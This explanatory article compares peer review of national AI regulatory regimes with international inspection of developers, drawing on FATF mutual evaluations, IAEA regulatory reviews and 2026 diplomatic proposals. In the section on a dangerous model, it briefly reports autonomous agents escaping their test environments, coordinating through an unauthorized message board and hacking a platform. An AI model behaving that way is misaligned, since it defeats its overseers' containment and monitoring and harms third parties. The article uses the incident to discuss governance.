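# Peer review of national AI safety regimes as an alternative to international inspection

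## How does reviewing a national regime differ from inspecting AI developers?

Peer review of national AI safety regimes is a proposed form of international oversight in which experts from other states examine how one state governs advanced AI and report non-binding findings. The regime they review consists of the state's laws, its regulators, those regulators' powers and staff, and their enforcement practice. Governments already use such reviews in other fields. Members of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, assess one another in turn. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends teams of foreign regulators to study a country's nuclear regulator. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) regularly consults with each member about its economic policy, but this is peer review only in a loose sense because the Fund's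 own staff do the examining.

An international inspector acts for a body that has a right of access, and examines sites, systems or records inside a state. In AI these would be the premises and models of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, rather than the national regime that regulates them. Talk of an "IAEA for AI" tends to obscure this difference, because the IAEA both inspects sites and reviews regulators. Its safeguards inspectors enter nuclear sites under standing agreements to check that no material has gone missing. Its regulatory review teams come when a government invites them, read statutes and licence files, and interview the regulator.

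Other states have an interest in both regime reviews and developer inspections because a model's effects can extend beyond the country where a company trained it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a survey of bodies that states might create, argued that national regulation may be ineffective even within the state that adopts it, because AI products can be accessed across borders and the effects of accidents and misuse can cross them too.

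### Five arrangements, in order of intrusion

States have several ways of letting outsiders judge how they handle a danger. The table sets out five, beginning with the least intrusive.

| Arrangement | Who looks | At what | By what right | Who decides what follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | The state's own officials | Whatever laws and practices they choose to describe | No outsider needs one; others read the report | The state |
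| Peer review | Experts from other states, usually with a secretariat | Laws, regulators and the files the state shows them | An invitation, or a promise the state made on joining a body | The state, under pressure from its peers |
| Compulsory audit of a regime | Auditors from an international body | Laws and regulators, against a fixed list of requirements | A treaty or standing agreement that obliges the state to receive them | The state must answer the findings; the body can report a failure to other members |
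| Certification of a jurisdiction | A certifying body or a foreign government | Whether the regime as a whole meets an entry standard | The state's application, or the certifier's control of its own market | The certifier grants or withholds approval; other states attach consequences |
| Inspection of sites | International inspectors | Premises, equipment, records and staff | A treaty right of access | The international body finds a breach; its member states choose the response |

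Self-reporting takes few resources, but its weakness is that governments are describing their own conduct. The UN Security Council has relied on it since 2004, when it asked all states to report on their laws for keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. A peer review adds reviewers who do the same work in their own countries and can ask to see the records behind a claim. In a compulsory audit, the auditors may ask much the same questions, but the government has given up the choice of whether to receive them. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits national aviation authorities on this compulsory basis.

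Certification makes market entry depend on a judgment of the national regime. The US Federal Aviation Administration rates foreign aviation authorities, and airlines from a country that fails may not open new routes to the United States. An AI certifier could similarly approve jurisdictions instead of companies.

In the arrangements described so far, outsiders deal with the state. Only inspection goes past the government to the company or plant, and this distinction matters most for AI. However, more intrusive arrangements do not always have more severe consequences. A refusal of certification can close a market even if no one has seen any secrets. FATF assessors do not inspect banks, yet FATF keeps a public grey list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring for serious deficiencies.

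### What a state keeps and what it cedes

In practice, an international oversight arrangement divides sovereignty into at least five parts, and a state can give up one while keeping the others. Governments often speak as if oversight would take away their sovereignty as a whole.

Consent to the visit is the power to decide whether and when a team may come. Access to secrets is separate, since a government may welcome a team and still show it nothing classified. Control over the verdict is the power to settle what the findings say, and control over publication is the power to decide whether parliaments, investors and journalists see them. The power to act covers any measures that might follow, such as amending a law, fining a company or closing a site.

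Existing bodies divide control between governments and reviewers in different ways. IMF members must consult with the Fund under its founding treaty, but the Fund needs a member's consent to publish the staff report. A government that invites an IAEA regulatory review chooses when it happens and can keep the report restricted, though the visiting team writes its own findings. FATF members agree in advance to be assessed and rated and to have the results published, while their parliaments still write their laws. Even inspection leaves a state some control. IAEA safeguards inspectors cannot shut down a reactor; they report to the agency, whose board of member states may refer a breach to the Security Council.

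In a peer review, experts from other states examine one state's laws and regulators and issue non-binding findings. The reviewed state lets others judge its regime, but it keeps the power to act and nearly always keeps control over its secrets. Rules on consent and publication vary between schemes.

### One dangerous model, two examinations

Suppose a developer trains a model that can break into well-defended computer networks without human help, and uses it only inside the company. A recent incident makes this plausible. In July 2026 a swarm of autonomous agents built by OpenAI broke out of its testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, according to a brief by the UN's scientific panel on AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) summarizes the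 brief.

An inspector would visit the developer, ask for the records of the training run and the results of the company's own tests, and compare both with what the company had declared. They might also test the model themselves. They would check whether the test environment had a route to the open internet, who could copy the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model), and what the agents did, according to the logs. They could then report whether that model had a dangerous capability on that date and whether the company had contained it.

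A peer reviewer would go to the regulator, if there is one, and ask whether the law obliges a developer to report a dangerous test result before release or only afterwards, whether the regulator may enter the premises and demand documents, whether it has ever done so, and how many of its staff could read a test report critically. A competent reviewer would also follow one past incident through the files to see whether officials heard of it from the company or from the newspapers, and what they did next. The finding would concern the regime, for instance that the regulator has the legal power to enter premises but no staff trained to use it.

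Reviewing a national regime and inspecting developers would each miss problems that the other could find. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that the publicly known escapes of 2026 all happened during testing, before the systems reached customers. A reviewer could discover from the statute alone that a country's rules for developers apply only from release and so don't cover internal deployment. But the reviewer could not catch a developer that hides a model from its own government. An inspector might, but a clean inspection of one laboratory is little evidence about the next one, or about what the authorities would do if something went wrong there.

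### Why states with frontier developers resist inspectors

The American government presents its objection to international control as a defence of self-rule. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme of control. Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* reported similar remarks from him earlier in the year. Rivalry with China also underlies the objection. The day before Kratsios spoke, President Trump told the General Assembly that the country leads China "by a lot" and that whoever wins superintelligence, his preferred word for AI, wins. A government that believes this has little reason to let outsiders slow its developers down. But Kratsios also urged other governments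 to legislate for their own people, as America's representatives would for theirs. Peer review is more compatible with that position than inspection is, because it leaves each country in charge of its own laws. It is doubtful that Washington would agree, since Kratsios warned in the same speech that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Secrecy is a more lasting reason to refuse foreign inspectors, and would probably survive a change of president. A nuclear inspector can count and weigh material without taking any of it away, but anyone who copies a frontier model's weights has the model. An inspector with enough access to judge the model properly could therefore leak it to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, a step that President Macron of France called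 "strictly nationalist", as SecurityWeek reported. A government that denies foreigners the use of a model is unlikely to give foreign inspectors access to its weights. China's public position is friendlier. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes it as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, though that position does not commit China to admitting inspectors to its laboratories.

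Some governments have built technical expertise in AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. The prime ministers of Britain and Japan cited the expertise of their countries' institutes, the AI Security Institute and the AI Safety Institute, at an international meeting in November 2026, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Most institutes study what an inspector would, but they have no regulatory powers. They need a developer's permission to test a model and cannot forbid its release. Several belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) and so look like a natural source of reviewers, although judging a statute requires different skills from testing a model.

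### Proposals for an international institution

Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, sorted the possible institutions into four models. A Commission on Frontier AI would establish a scientific consensus on risks and opportunities, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help states implement them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to the technology, and an AI Safety Project would pool researchers and computing power, like the particle-physics laboratory CERN.

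Peer review falls under the governance organization, for which the survey names ICAO, the IAEA and FATF as precedents. These three bodies use different methods, and the survey's category of monitoring compliance, which includes audits, evaluations, certificates and licences, does not distinguish checking a regime from checking a developer. The survey's table does distinguish purposes. It describes setting standards and supporting their implementation as ways to harmonize regulation and make development safer, but not to address geopolitical rivalry, which calls for monitoring and control over inputs such as chips. If this is right, a peer review that only helps willing states improve their laws would not affect the race between unwilling ones. The survey also calls adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides "highly difficult", though it allows that the great powers might share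 an interest in safe systems.

In September 2026 a group of governments took up the idea of an institution. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement at UN headquarters on 21 September, and Stubb's office published the text as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories address three audiences:

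- They want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- They want governments and regional organizations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and give countries in all regions access to trusted evaluation.
- They want UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

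Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and Finland, which had two signatories. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026), nor did Japan or India (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Most frontier developers work in the United States and China. The text is not binding, sets no thresholds and does not specify what "verification" would check. An inspection body would satisfy the term and, on a modest reading, so would a programme of peer reviews.

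The statement stayed open for endorsement, but in late November Biometric Update still counted 22 signatories. By then France had sponsored its own text, the "Paris call for AI safety and security", which it joined on 9 November with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Under it, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral accept some independent testing and promise to shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* counts ten companies and Libnanews seven. The United States and China again did not sign, and the French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the pledge lacks enforcement power. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, took part in the Paris meeting and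 prefers to pursue an agreement through the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the September call and repeated its request for an institution, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The mechanisms it could build on are new. The General Assembly established a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance only in August 2025, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further on 26 September and proposed that states explore a framework convention on AI safeguards. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* likens this to the climate convention, a broad treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions. Balakrishnan cited the IAEA as a model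 for verification, and according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, he saw a lack of trust among countries as the fundamental problem. He suggested starting modestly, with comparable testing methods and quick reporting of serious incidents across borders.

Member states were sharply divided in November, when the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, over American and European objections. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), relying on a UN press release, gives 47 abstentions, while *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), from the Russian news site CNews, gives 42. The draft concerns civilian AI, wider access for developing countries and the danger of monopoly. The full Assembly was due to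 consider it in December and also scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December, to prepare for the next Global Dialogue in May 2027.

According to Biometric Update, Singapore's convention would leave unsettled whether one country would recognize an evaluation made in another, and whether an international body would have enforcement powers or leave implementation to national governments. If governments handle implementation, the convention's value will depend on national regimes that other countries don't yet have an agreed way to judge.

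## How does a FATF mutual evaluation work?

Governments have agreed to judge one another's controls on money laundering through FATF. It was founded in 1989 and has 40 members, according to Singapore Law Watch. Its standard is a set of 40 Recommendations against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. A country that follows them makes laundering a crime, requires banks to identify customers and report suspicious transactions, and gives its police and supervisors the power to enforce these rules. Regional bodies modelled on FATF evaluate most of the countries outside it. Under FATF's *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up*, those bodies, the IMF and the World Bank should all use the same or similar procedures.

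### From the questionnaire to the plenary

A complete evaluation takes up to 18 months, according to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*. FATF (2024) set the steps and deadlines in the October 2024 edition of its procedures, which it has since amended, most recently in June 2026. The plenary, where all members meet three times a year to make FATF's decisions, sets the evaluation schedule. It considers first how long ago a country was last evaluated, then the risks the country faces and the size of its economy and financial sector.

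FATF's president appoints five or six trained experts, mostly officials from other member countries. They must include at least one lawyer, one finance specialist and one law enforcement specialist. The country under assessment has no say in the choice. Members are required to supply experts, and any that has not supplied its share by June 2031, when the current round ends, will have to pay a charge instead.

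Seven months before the visit, the country returns a questionnaire on changes to its laws, with its own account of the risks it faces. FATF meanwhile asks other governments how well the country has cooperated with them, such as by answering requests for evidence, and the country may respond to their comments. The assessors then decide which areas deserve more or less attention. They try to agree on this with the country but make the final decision themselves. They review the laws remotely and send the country two drafts of the legal analysis, the second with preliminary ratings. About four months before the visit, the country also submits evidence of results, such as statistics and case studies.

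Throughout the evaluation, the burden of proof is on the assessed country, which must prove its compliance to the other FATF members to be treated as compliant. Assessors cannot search offices or compel witnesses, but gaps in the evidence count against the government. This rule partly substitutes for an inspector's right of access. Governments may redact the documents they hand over. If they miss deadlines, the team can finish the report with the evidence it has. Assessors count only measures in force by the end of the visit, so bills still before parliament earn no credit.

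The visit normally lasts 13 to 16 working days. The assessors spend nine or ten of these meeting ministries, supervisors, police, prosecutors, banks and other businesses, and they can ask to see companies without an official in the room. The host provides an office and must take precautions against listening devices. At the closing meeting, the assessors hand over a written summary of their preliminary findings.

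The plenary discussion takes place at least 29 weeks later, and the country and the assessors spend much of that time disputing findings and ratings. The country has four weeks to comment on a first draft of the full report. It can comment again on the second draft while three outside reviewers, from countries other than the assessors' own, check the text against the standards and earlier reports. Both sides receive the reviewers' comments, but the reviewers cannot change the report. The assessors and national officials then meet in person to settle what they can. The draft then goes to every delegation, and the chairs of a working group select the most important disagreements, usually five and never more than seven.

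The plenary debates a report for three or four hours. The assessed country may speak but not vote, and the other members need a consensus to overrule the assessors. After adoption, FATF's members and the regional bodies have two weeks to raise any serious problem of quality or consistency. FATF publishes the report unless at least two of them raise the same problem. The plenary adopted evaluations of the United States and Mexico in October 2026, and ABC Color's *Mónaco, Bulgaria, Costa de Marfil y RD del Congo salen* (2026) reported that FATF would publish them in December, once this check was complete.

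### Two scores for one regime

Every report contains two sets of ratings. The first covers technical compliance, or whether the required laws and powers exist. Assessors check a list of criteria for each of the 40 Recommendations, then give it an overall rating of compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. The second covers effectiveness, or whether those laws and powers produce the intended results. FATF divides these results into 11 Immediate Outcomes, such as the successful prosecution of money launderers or the recovery of criminal assets, and assessors rate each one high, substantial, moderate or low.

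A lawyer can settle most questions of technical compliance by reading a country's laws. Assessing effectiveness requires case files, statistics and interviews, as well as judgment, because FATF's expectations depend on the risks a country faces. FATF once concentrated on the law but now puts the main emphasis on effectiveness, because it found that countries could pass the right laws without making them work. A regulator with the power to enter premises but no staff trained to use it would rate well on technical compliance and poorly on effectiveness.

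### Singapore's report of 2026

Singapore was among the first countries evaluated in the fifth and current round. FATF examined it jointly with the Asia/Pacific Group, the regional body to which Singapore also belongs. The visit ended on 18 July 2025, and FATF's page *Singapore* lists a plenary discussion scheduled for February 2026. FATF published the report on 6 May 2026. The ratings below come from that report, *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026), which pairs each outcome with the most directly relevant Recommendations.

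| Immediate Outcome | Effectiveness | Technical compliance of the related Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Understanding of risk, policy and coordination | Substantial | 1 compliant, 1 largely compliant |
| 2. International cooperation | Substantial | 4 compliant, 1 largely compliant |
| 3. Supervision of banks and virtual-asset firms | Substantial | 12 compliant, 3 largely compliant |
| 4. Supervision of other businesses | Substantial | 1 compliant, 2 largely compliant |
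| 5. Transparency about who owns companies and trusts | Moderate | 2 partially compliant |
| 6. Financial intelligence | Substantial | 1 largely compliant |
| 7. Money laundering investigations and prosecutions | Moderate | 1 compliant |
| 8. Asset recovery | Substantial | 2 largely compliant |
| 9. Terrorist financing investigations and prosecutions | Substantial | 1 largely compliant |
| 10. Prevention of terrorist financing and related sanctions | Moderate | 1 compliant, 1 largely compliant |
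| 11. Sanctions against the financing of weapons proliferation | Moderate | 1 largely compliant |

Five further Recommendations relate to several outcomes. Singapore was compliant with four of them and largely compliant with the other. In total, it was compliant with 24 Recommendations, largely compliant with 14 and partially compliant with two. For effectiveness, it received seven substantial ratings and four moderate ones, and none at the top or bottom of the scale.

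The gap between law and practice is widest in the seventh outcome. Singapore was fully compliant on the offence of money laundering and on the duties and powers of its investigators, but only moderately effective. In five years the authorities opened 11,189 laundering investigations. More than 80% began with complaints from victims of online fraud, while the police opened far fewer into corruption, tax crime or laundering through trade, which are also serious risks for a financial centre. Investigators referred 7,594 cases to the prosecution service, which charged 682 people and won convictions in 82% of the cases it brought. Most penalties fell on "money mules", people who let criminals use their bank accounts, and few on professional launderers or companies. Part of the difficulty was that the law, though fully compliant, was hard for prosecutors to use. Singapore introduced new offences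 to make such prosecutions easier, but too recently for the assessors to judge the effect.

In other areas the law itself fell short. Singapore keeps a central register of the people who ultimately own its companies, but the registry does little to verify what companies file, and the rules for trusts also had gaps. Singapore had most of the necessary laws on weapons proliferation, and its courts had convicted 22 people and eight companies or other organizations of breaching export controls or sanctions on North Korea. FATF still found too few safeguards for a shipping and financial hub so exposed to proliferation risk.

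Assessors judge such numbers against the country's risks rather than by a fixed formula. Singapore brought only six prosecutions from 126 terrorist financing investigations, a smaller share than for money laundering, but earned a substantial rating on terrorist financing because the assessors thought its record largely fitted the threat. Comparing two countries' ratings therefore means comparing assessors' judgments about risk as well as the countries' records.

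In its evaluation of Singapore, FATF praised the authorities' competence and coordination, but added that the system "must be sharper in producing demonstrable and consistent risk-based results". Singapore's Ministry of Finance told the public in *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime* (2026) that the report "strongly affirmed" a robust and effective system.

### What changed in the fifth round

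Earlier rounds of evaluations lasted ten years on average, so a report could describe a regime that had since changed completely. FATF adopted a new methodology in February 2022 and began using it in 2024, on a six-year cycle. FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance* explains that assessors now give more weight to a country's largest risks, so a government gets less credit for easy convictions in low-risk areas. They also reassess a law only if it or the standard has changed, or if they have reason to doubt the old rating, which leaves more time to assess effectiveness. JD Supra attributes the changes to weaknesses found in earlier evaluations, including poor awareness of risk outside the financial sector and too few successful prosecutions.

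The most practical change is a roadmap of Key Recommended Actions, normally two or three for each outcome with a moderate or low rating. FATF's president sends it to the responsible minister, and the country has three years to carry it out. Singapore's actions include prioritizing complex, high-value laundering cases and dealing with the offices in Singapore that represent foreign shipping registries, according to FATF's *Singapore's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2026).

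Ratings also determine how closely FATF monitors a country afterwards. Regular follow-up is the default, and enhanced follow-up is for members whose systems need major improvement. Countries with the worst results go to the International Co-operation Review Group, which prepares decisions on the grey list. Under the October 2024 edition of the procedures, any one of the results in a column is enough to place a country in that category.

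| Area of the ratings | Enhanced follow-up | Referral to the review group | Singapore, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 Recommendations | 5 or more partially compliant, or 1 non-compliant | 15 or more partially compliant or non-compliant | 2 partially compliant |
| Six core Recommendations | 1 partially compliant | 3 partially compliant or non-compliant | All compliant or largely compliant |
| Moderate outcomes | 6 or more | 9 or more moderate or low, at least 2 of them low | 4 |
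| Low outcomes | 1 or more | 6 or more | None |

The core Recommendations cover the offences of money laundering and terrorist financing, sanctions against terrorists, customer checks, record keeping and reports of suspicious transactions. Singapore met none of the thresholds for enhanced follow-up and went into regular follow-up. Mothership (2026) noted that this was an improvement on 2016, when Singapore was placed in enhanced follow-up. It would have returned to enhanced follow-up had two more outcomes been rated moderate.

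After three years, a country reports on its own progress. Experts from other members analyse the report if the country is in enhanced follow-up, but not if it is in regular follow-up. FATF (2022) promises that measures will follow automatically if a country still has important actions outstanding. In the 2024 text, the first measure is a mission to the country's ministers within six months. FATF can then state publicly that the country does not sufficiently comply, and as a last resort the plenary may consider suspending or ending its membership.

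### How a country enters and leaves the grey list

The review group first decides which of the cases referred to it matter most to the international financial system, so referral alone does not put a country on the grey list. The group actively reviews FATF members, high-income countries and countries whose money supply (cash and bank deposits) exceeds $10 billion. Other countries wait in a pool, though the group can review any of them if it sees a reason. It can also exempt a least developed country above the $10 billion line if it agrees that the risk is too low to justify active review.

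A country under active review has a year to work through its roadmap, or normally two years if it is one of the least developed. If it has not completed all or most of the work, reviewers from other countries draw up a revised plan with deadlines, and FATF asks the government for a high-level political commitment. Once the country agrees and the plenary adopts the plan, FATF publicly names the country as a jurisdiction under increased monitoring. Any delegation with direct knowledge of serious failings can also nominate a country for review, and a country that refuses to take part in evaluations or to publish the results comes under review too.

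To leave the list, a country must complete the plan and then host a visit by at least five reviewers. The visit normally lasts two days, and the reviewers check that the reforms work and that ministers intend to keep them. According to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026), FATF listed Côte d'Ivoire on 25 October 2024, judged on 19 June 2026 that it had substantially finished its plan, and removed it on 30 October after the visit.

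FATF's increased monitoring list had 22 jurisdictions in February 2026, according to Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026). In June, FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina and removed Algeria and Namibia (U.S. Treasury, *READOUT*, 2026). The October plenary removed Côte d'Ivoire and three others and added none, which left 18.

If a listed government falls behind on most of its actions or withdraws its commitment, FATF can escalate, first by telling members to have their banks take extra care with the country and later by calling for countermeasures. It currently calls for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea and for extra care with Myanmar. These three countries are commonly called the blacklist. Vietnam, still on the grey list, has until February 2027 to show tangible improvement.

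### What a state keeps and what it loses

Singapore still decides what its money-laundering law says, whom its prosecutors charge and how heavily its regulator fines a bank. It also keeps its plenary vote on the standards and on other countries' reports. Even the grey list depends on other countries' laws for its effect. According to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026), American banks' obligations come from US statutes and regulations, and a listing does not by itself require stricter checks on every customer with a connection to the country.

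In practice, a member has less freedom than the formal position suggests. It cannot choose its assessors, veto a rating or keep a bad report private. The roadmap also covers decisions that governments usually regard as their own, such as how police should spend their time. Singapore had chosen to pursue every offence that affected its citizens within its borders, where it has the most influence. FATF now expects it to prioritize complex cases, many of which originate abroad. A grey-listed country has even less freedom, because foreign banks may scrutinize its transactions more closely, whether or not any law requires it, which adds delay and cost.

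### Do members go easy on one another?

Assessors have a reason to be lenient, since officials from the country they judge may later judge theirs. Delegations may also treat allies more gently than rivals. To limit this bias, FATF requires assessors to declare conflicts of interest, draws the outside reviewers from different countries, and lets other governments contradict a country's account of how well it cooperates. The IMF or the World Bank may lead about one evaluation a year in place of FATF. The strongest protection is probably the consensus rule in the plenary, because a country's allies cannot improve its ratings as long as some members object.

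The same rule also protects a draft that is too generous, because members need a consensus to lower a rating and the check after adoption is only for serious errors. A sceptic could question Singapore's "substantial" rating for financial supervision. FATF found that most of the supervisor's activities were not based on risk, that its fines were out of proportion to the breaches, and that it lacked complete statistics on what its checks had covered or found. The assessors accepted case studies as evidence that the checks were rigorous. They may well have been right, as the supervisor covered its banks often and most banks understood their duties. But under a strict reading of the burden of proof, the missing statistics would have counted for more.

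Numerical thresholds leave less room for politics in deciding which countries to refer to the review group. They also make individual ratings matter more, so a country with five moderate outcomes has a strong reason to fight over a sixth. Later decisions depend more on diplomacy. If the reviewers on a case cannot agree, the country's status changes only if the review group or the plenary reaches a consensus, so determined allies can slow a listing. None of the 18 jurisdictions left on the list in October 2026 was a FATF member in its own right. That raises the suspicion of favouritism, but members also tend to be richer and to have better-staffed authorities, and FATF has listed members before, including Türkiye in 2021 and South Africa in 2023.

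Poor countries, by contrast, complain that the standard requires more than they can deliver. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in October 2026 that 84% of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries had a low rating, as reported in The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. FATF had already changed its listing criteria to concentrate on countries that pose a greater risk to the financial system, according to ThePrint's *FATF changes grey listing criteria to focus on nations posing greater risk*. The October plenary also agreed to introduce tailored assessments for countries with little administrative capacity, so that they can start with the most important reforms (The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026)).

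## How does an IAEA regulatory review work?

In the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), as in a FATF evaluation, foreign officials study a country's laws, visit for about two weeks and write a report against an agreed standard. But an IRRS mission takes place only if the government asks for one, and the report contains no ratings. The IAEA started the service in 2006 to replace several overlapping reviews and, by its own count, had carried out 149 missions by the end of 2024. It describes the service in an information sheet as "neither an inspection nor an audit" but a form of mutual learning, and team leaders tell their hosts the same on the first day.

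### From the invitation to the follow-up

The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018) set out the procedure. A government normally applies two or three years before the mission and agrees its scope with the IAEA. A full mission has ten modules. Four cover the duties of the government and the organization of the regulator, five cover the regulator's main tasks (licensing, safety assessment, inspection, enforcement and rule-making), and the last covers emergency planning. A full mission includes every agency that regulates radiation, whether in power stations or hospitals. A government that wants to exclude some agencies or facilities can have a limited mission instead.

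The host does most of the work, starting with a self-assessment. Its regulators answer a questionnaire on whether the required rules exist and whether they are applied. FATF draws a similar distinction between technical compliance and effectiveness. The regulators then list their shortcomings and draft a plan to correct them. The self-assessment and plan can take nine months or longer. Six to nine months before the mission, the team leader and an IAEA coordinator meet with the host, usually for two days, to settle the terms of reference. The team must receive the self-assessment two months before the visit, and the IAEA can postpone the mission if the material is too poor to review.

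A senior regulator leads the team, which normally has 12 to 21 members. Most are experienced regulators, and none may come from the host country. Unlike FATF, the IAEA consults the host when it selects the team.

During a visit of 9 to 15 days, the reviewers check the self-assessment against documents and interviews and watch the regulator at work. At a power plant, for example, they accompany the national inspectors and judge how the inspectors do their job, not whether the plant is safe. They also interview the plant's managers, preferably without the regulator in the room. This evidence is useful but limited, because the team needs to make only one visit per broad category of facility, the host arranges it in advance, and the inspectors know that foreign colleagues are watching.

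The team meets every evening to compare notes, and the host government's liaison officer attends, so the government hears criticisms as the team develops them. The government can correct factual errors in the draft report but cannot change the findings. If the government has not published the final report within 90 days, the IAEA publishes it, unless the government asks to keep it restricted.

A follow-up mission two to four years later checks what the country has done. The IAEA considers the follow-up integral to the process, but the host must request this mission too. The agency recommends a new review every ten years but cannot require one. Only members of the European Union have a legal duty to host missions at that interval.

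### Recommendations, suggestions and good practices

Each finding in a report has three parts: what the team observed, the passage of the IAEA safety standards it relied on, and its advice. The standards include Safety Requirements, which use "shall", and Safety Guides, which explain how to meet the requirements and use "should". The main text for these reviews, GSR Part 1, contains 36 requirements for governments and regulators. Findings come in three kinds, illustrated here with examples from the 2010 mission to the United States.

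| Finding | When a team makes one | Wording | Number in 2010 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | A Safety Requirement is unmet, or the country meets it only in part | "should" | 2 | Document how the regulator's management system fits together |
| Suggestion | The regulator could do better, whether or not it already meets the requirements | "should consider" | 20 | Tell plant operators clearly that safety is their responsibility |
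| Good practice | An arrangement is better than those generally seen elsewhere | Praise, for other countries to copy | 25 | Systematic training of staff and inspectors |

The IAEA warns in its reports against comparing the numbers of recommendations and suggestions between countries. Such comparisons can mislead because reviews differ in scope, and a team has far more to examine in a country with dozens of reactors than in one that uses radiation only in hospitals. Reviewers also combine similar faults from different modules into one finding. A recommendation may concern a missing law or a missing flow chart, and suggestions are meant mainly to prompt fresh thinking. The IAEA also accepts in its guidelines that there is "no absolute measure" of whether a regulatory system is adequate.

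The warning is sound, but following it has drawbacks. FATF can use its ratings to decide which countries need closer monitoring, while the IAEA has no equivalent way to do this. A parliament or neighbouring country that reads an IRRS report will learn about dozens of separate points, but not whether the regime as a whole is good enough.

### The United States mission of 2010

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) limited the review to operating power plants because it thought a full mission too burdensome, the head of its staff later told the commissioners (Gavrilas, 2024, *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Mission Scoping Results and Recommendation*). The review left out research reactors, fuel factories, waste, transport and medical sources.

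The review team spent two weeks in the United States in October 2010. According to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Report to the United States of America* (2011), the team had 14 reviewers, led by a Finn with a Japanese deputy. One reviewer was Chinese, so great-power rivalry did not at that time prevent China from helping to review the US regulator. The reviewers observed an emergency exercise, visited the Limerick and Salem power plants and watched Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors at work.

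The IAEA reviewers found a "comprehensive and consistent regulatory system" and were satisfied that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was independent in law and in practice. They noted that its commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, that no more than three of the five can belong to one party, and that a president can remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Such a finding can go out of date. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed a commissioner, Christopher Hanson, who said he was given no cause.

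Both recommendations concerned the NRC's internal management system. The team's more substantial criticisms carried less formal weight. American operators had been slower than many foreign ones to upgrade equipment voluntarily, and the NRC did not require them to carry out the comprehensive periodic safety reviews that were usual elsewhere. The team asked the United States to learn from the results of other countries' reviews, but did not ask it to introduce its own. The Fukushima accident happened five months later, and the NRC's own task force then concentrated on earthquakes, floods and the loss of electrical power, which neither recommendation had addressed. This shows that a good report does not guarantee safety, though it was not necessarily a failure by the team, because a review of how a regulator works is not designed to reassess the dangers at each plant.

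Requirement 5 of GSR Part 1 obliges a government to "expressly assign" the main responsibility for safety to the operator of a facility. American law did not do this directly, so the team reviewing the United States suggested that the NRC give operators a clear and consistent message about it. The NRC's managers raised the matter in speeches to the industry, and in June 2011 the commission included a sentence about it in a policy statement on safety culture. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-Up Report to the United States* (2014) records the follow-up team's judgment that these steps were aimed at complying with the requirement. This was a lenient reading, since speeches and a policy statement are not law. Under the 2018 guidelines, any failure to meet a requirement must lead to a recommendation, which is stronger than a suggestion, so a team today might well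 issue one.

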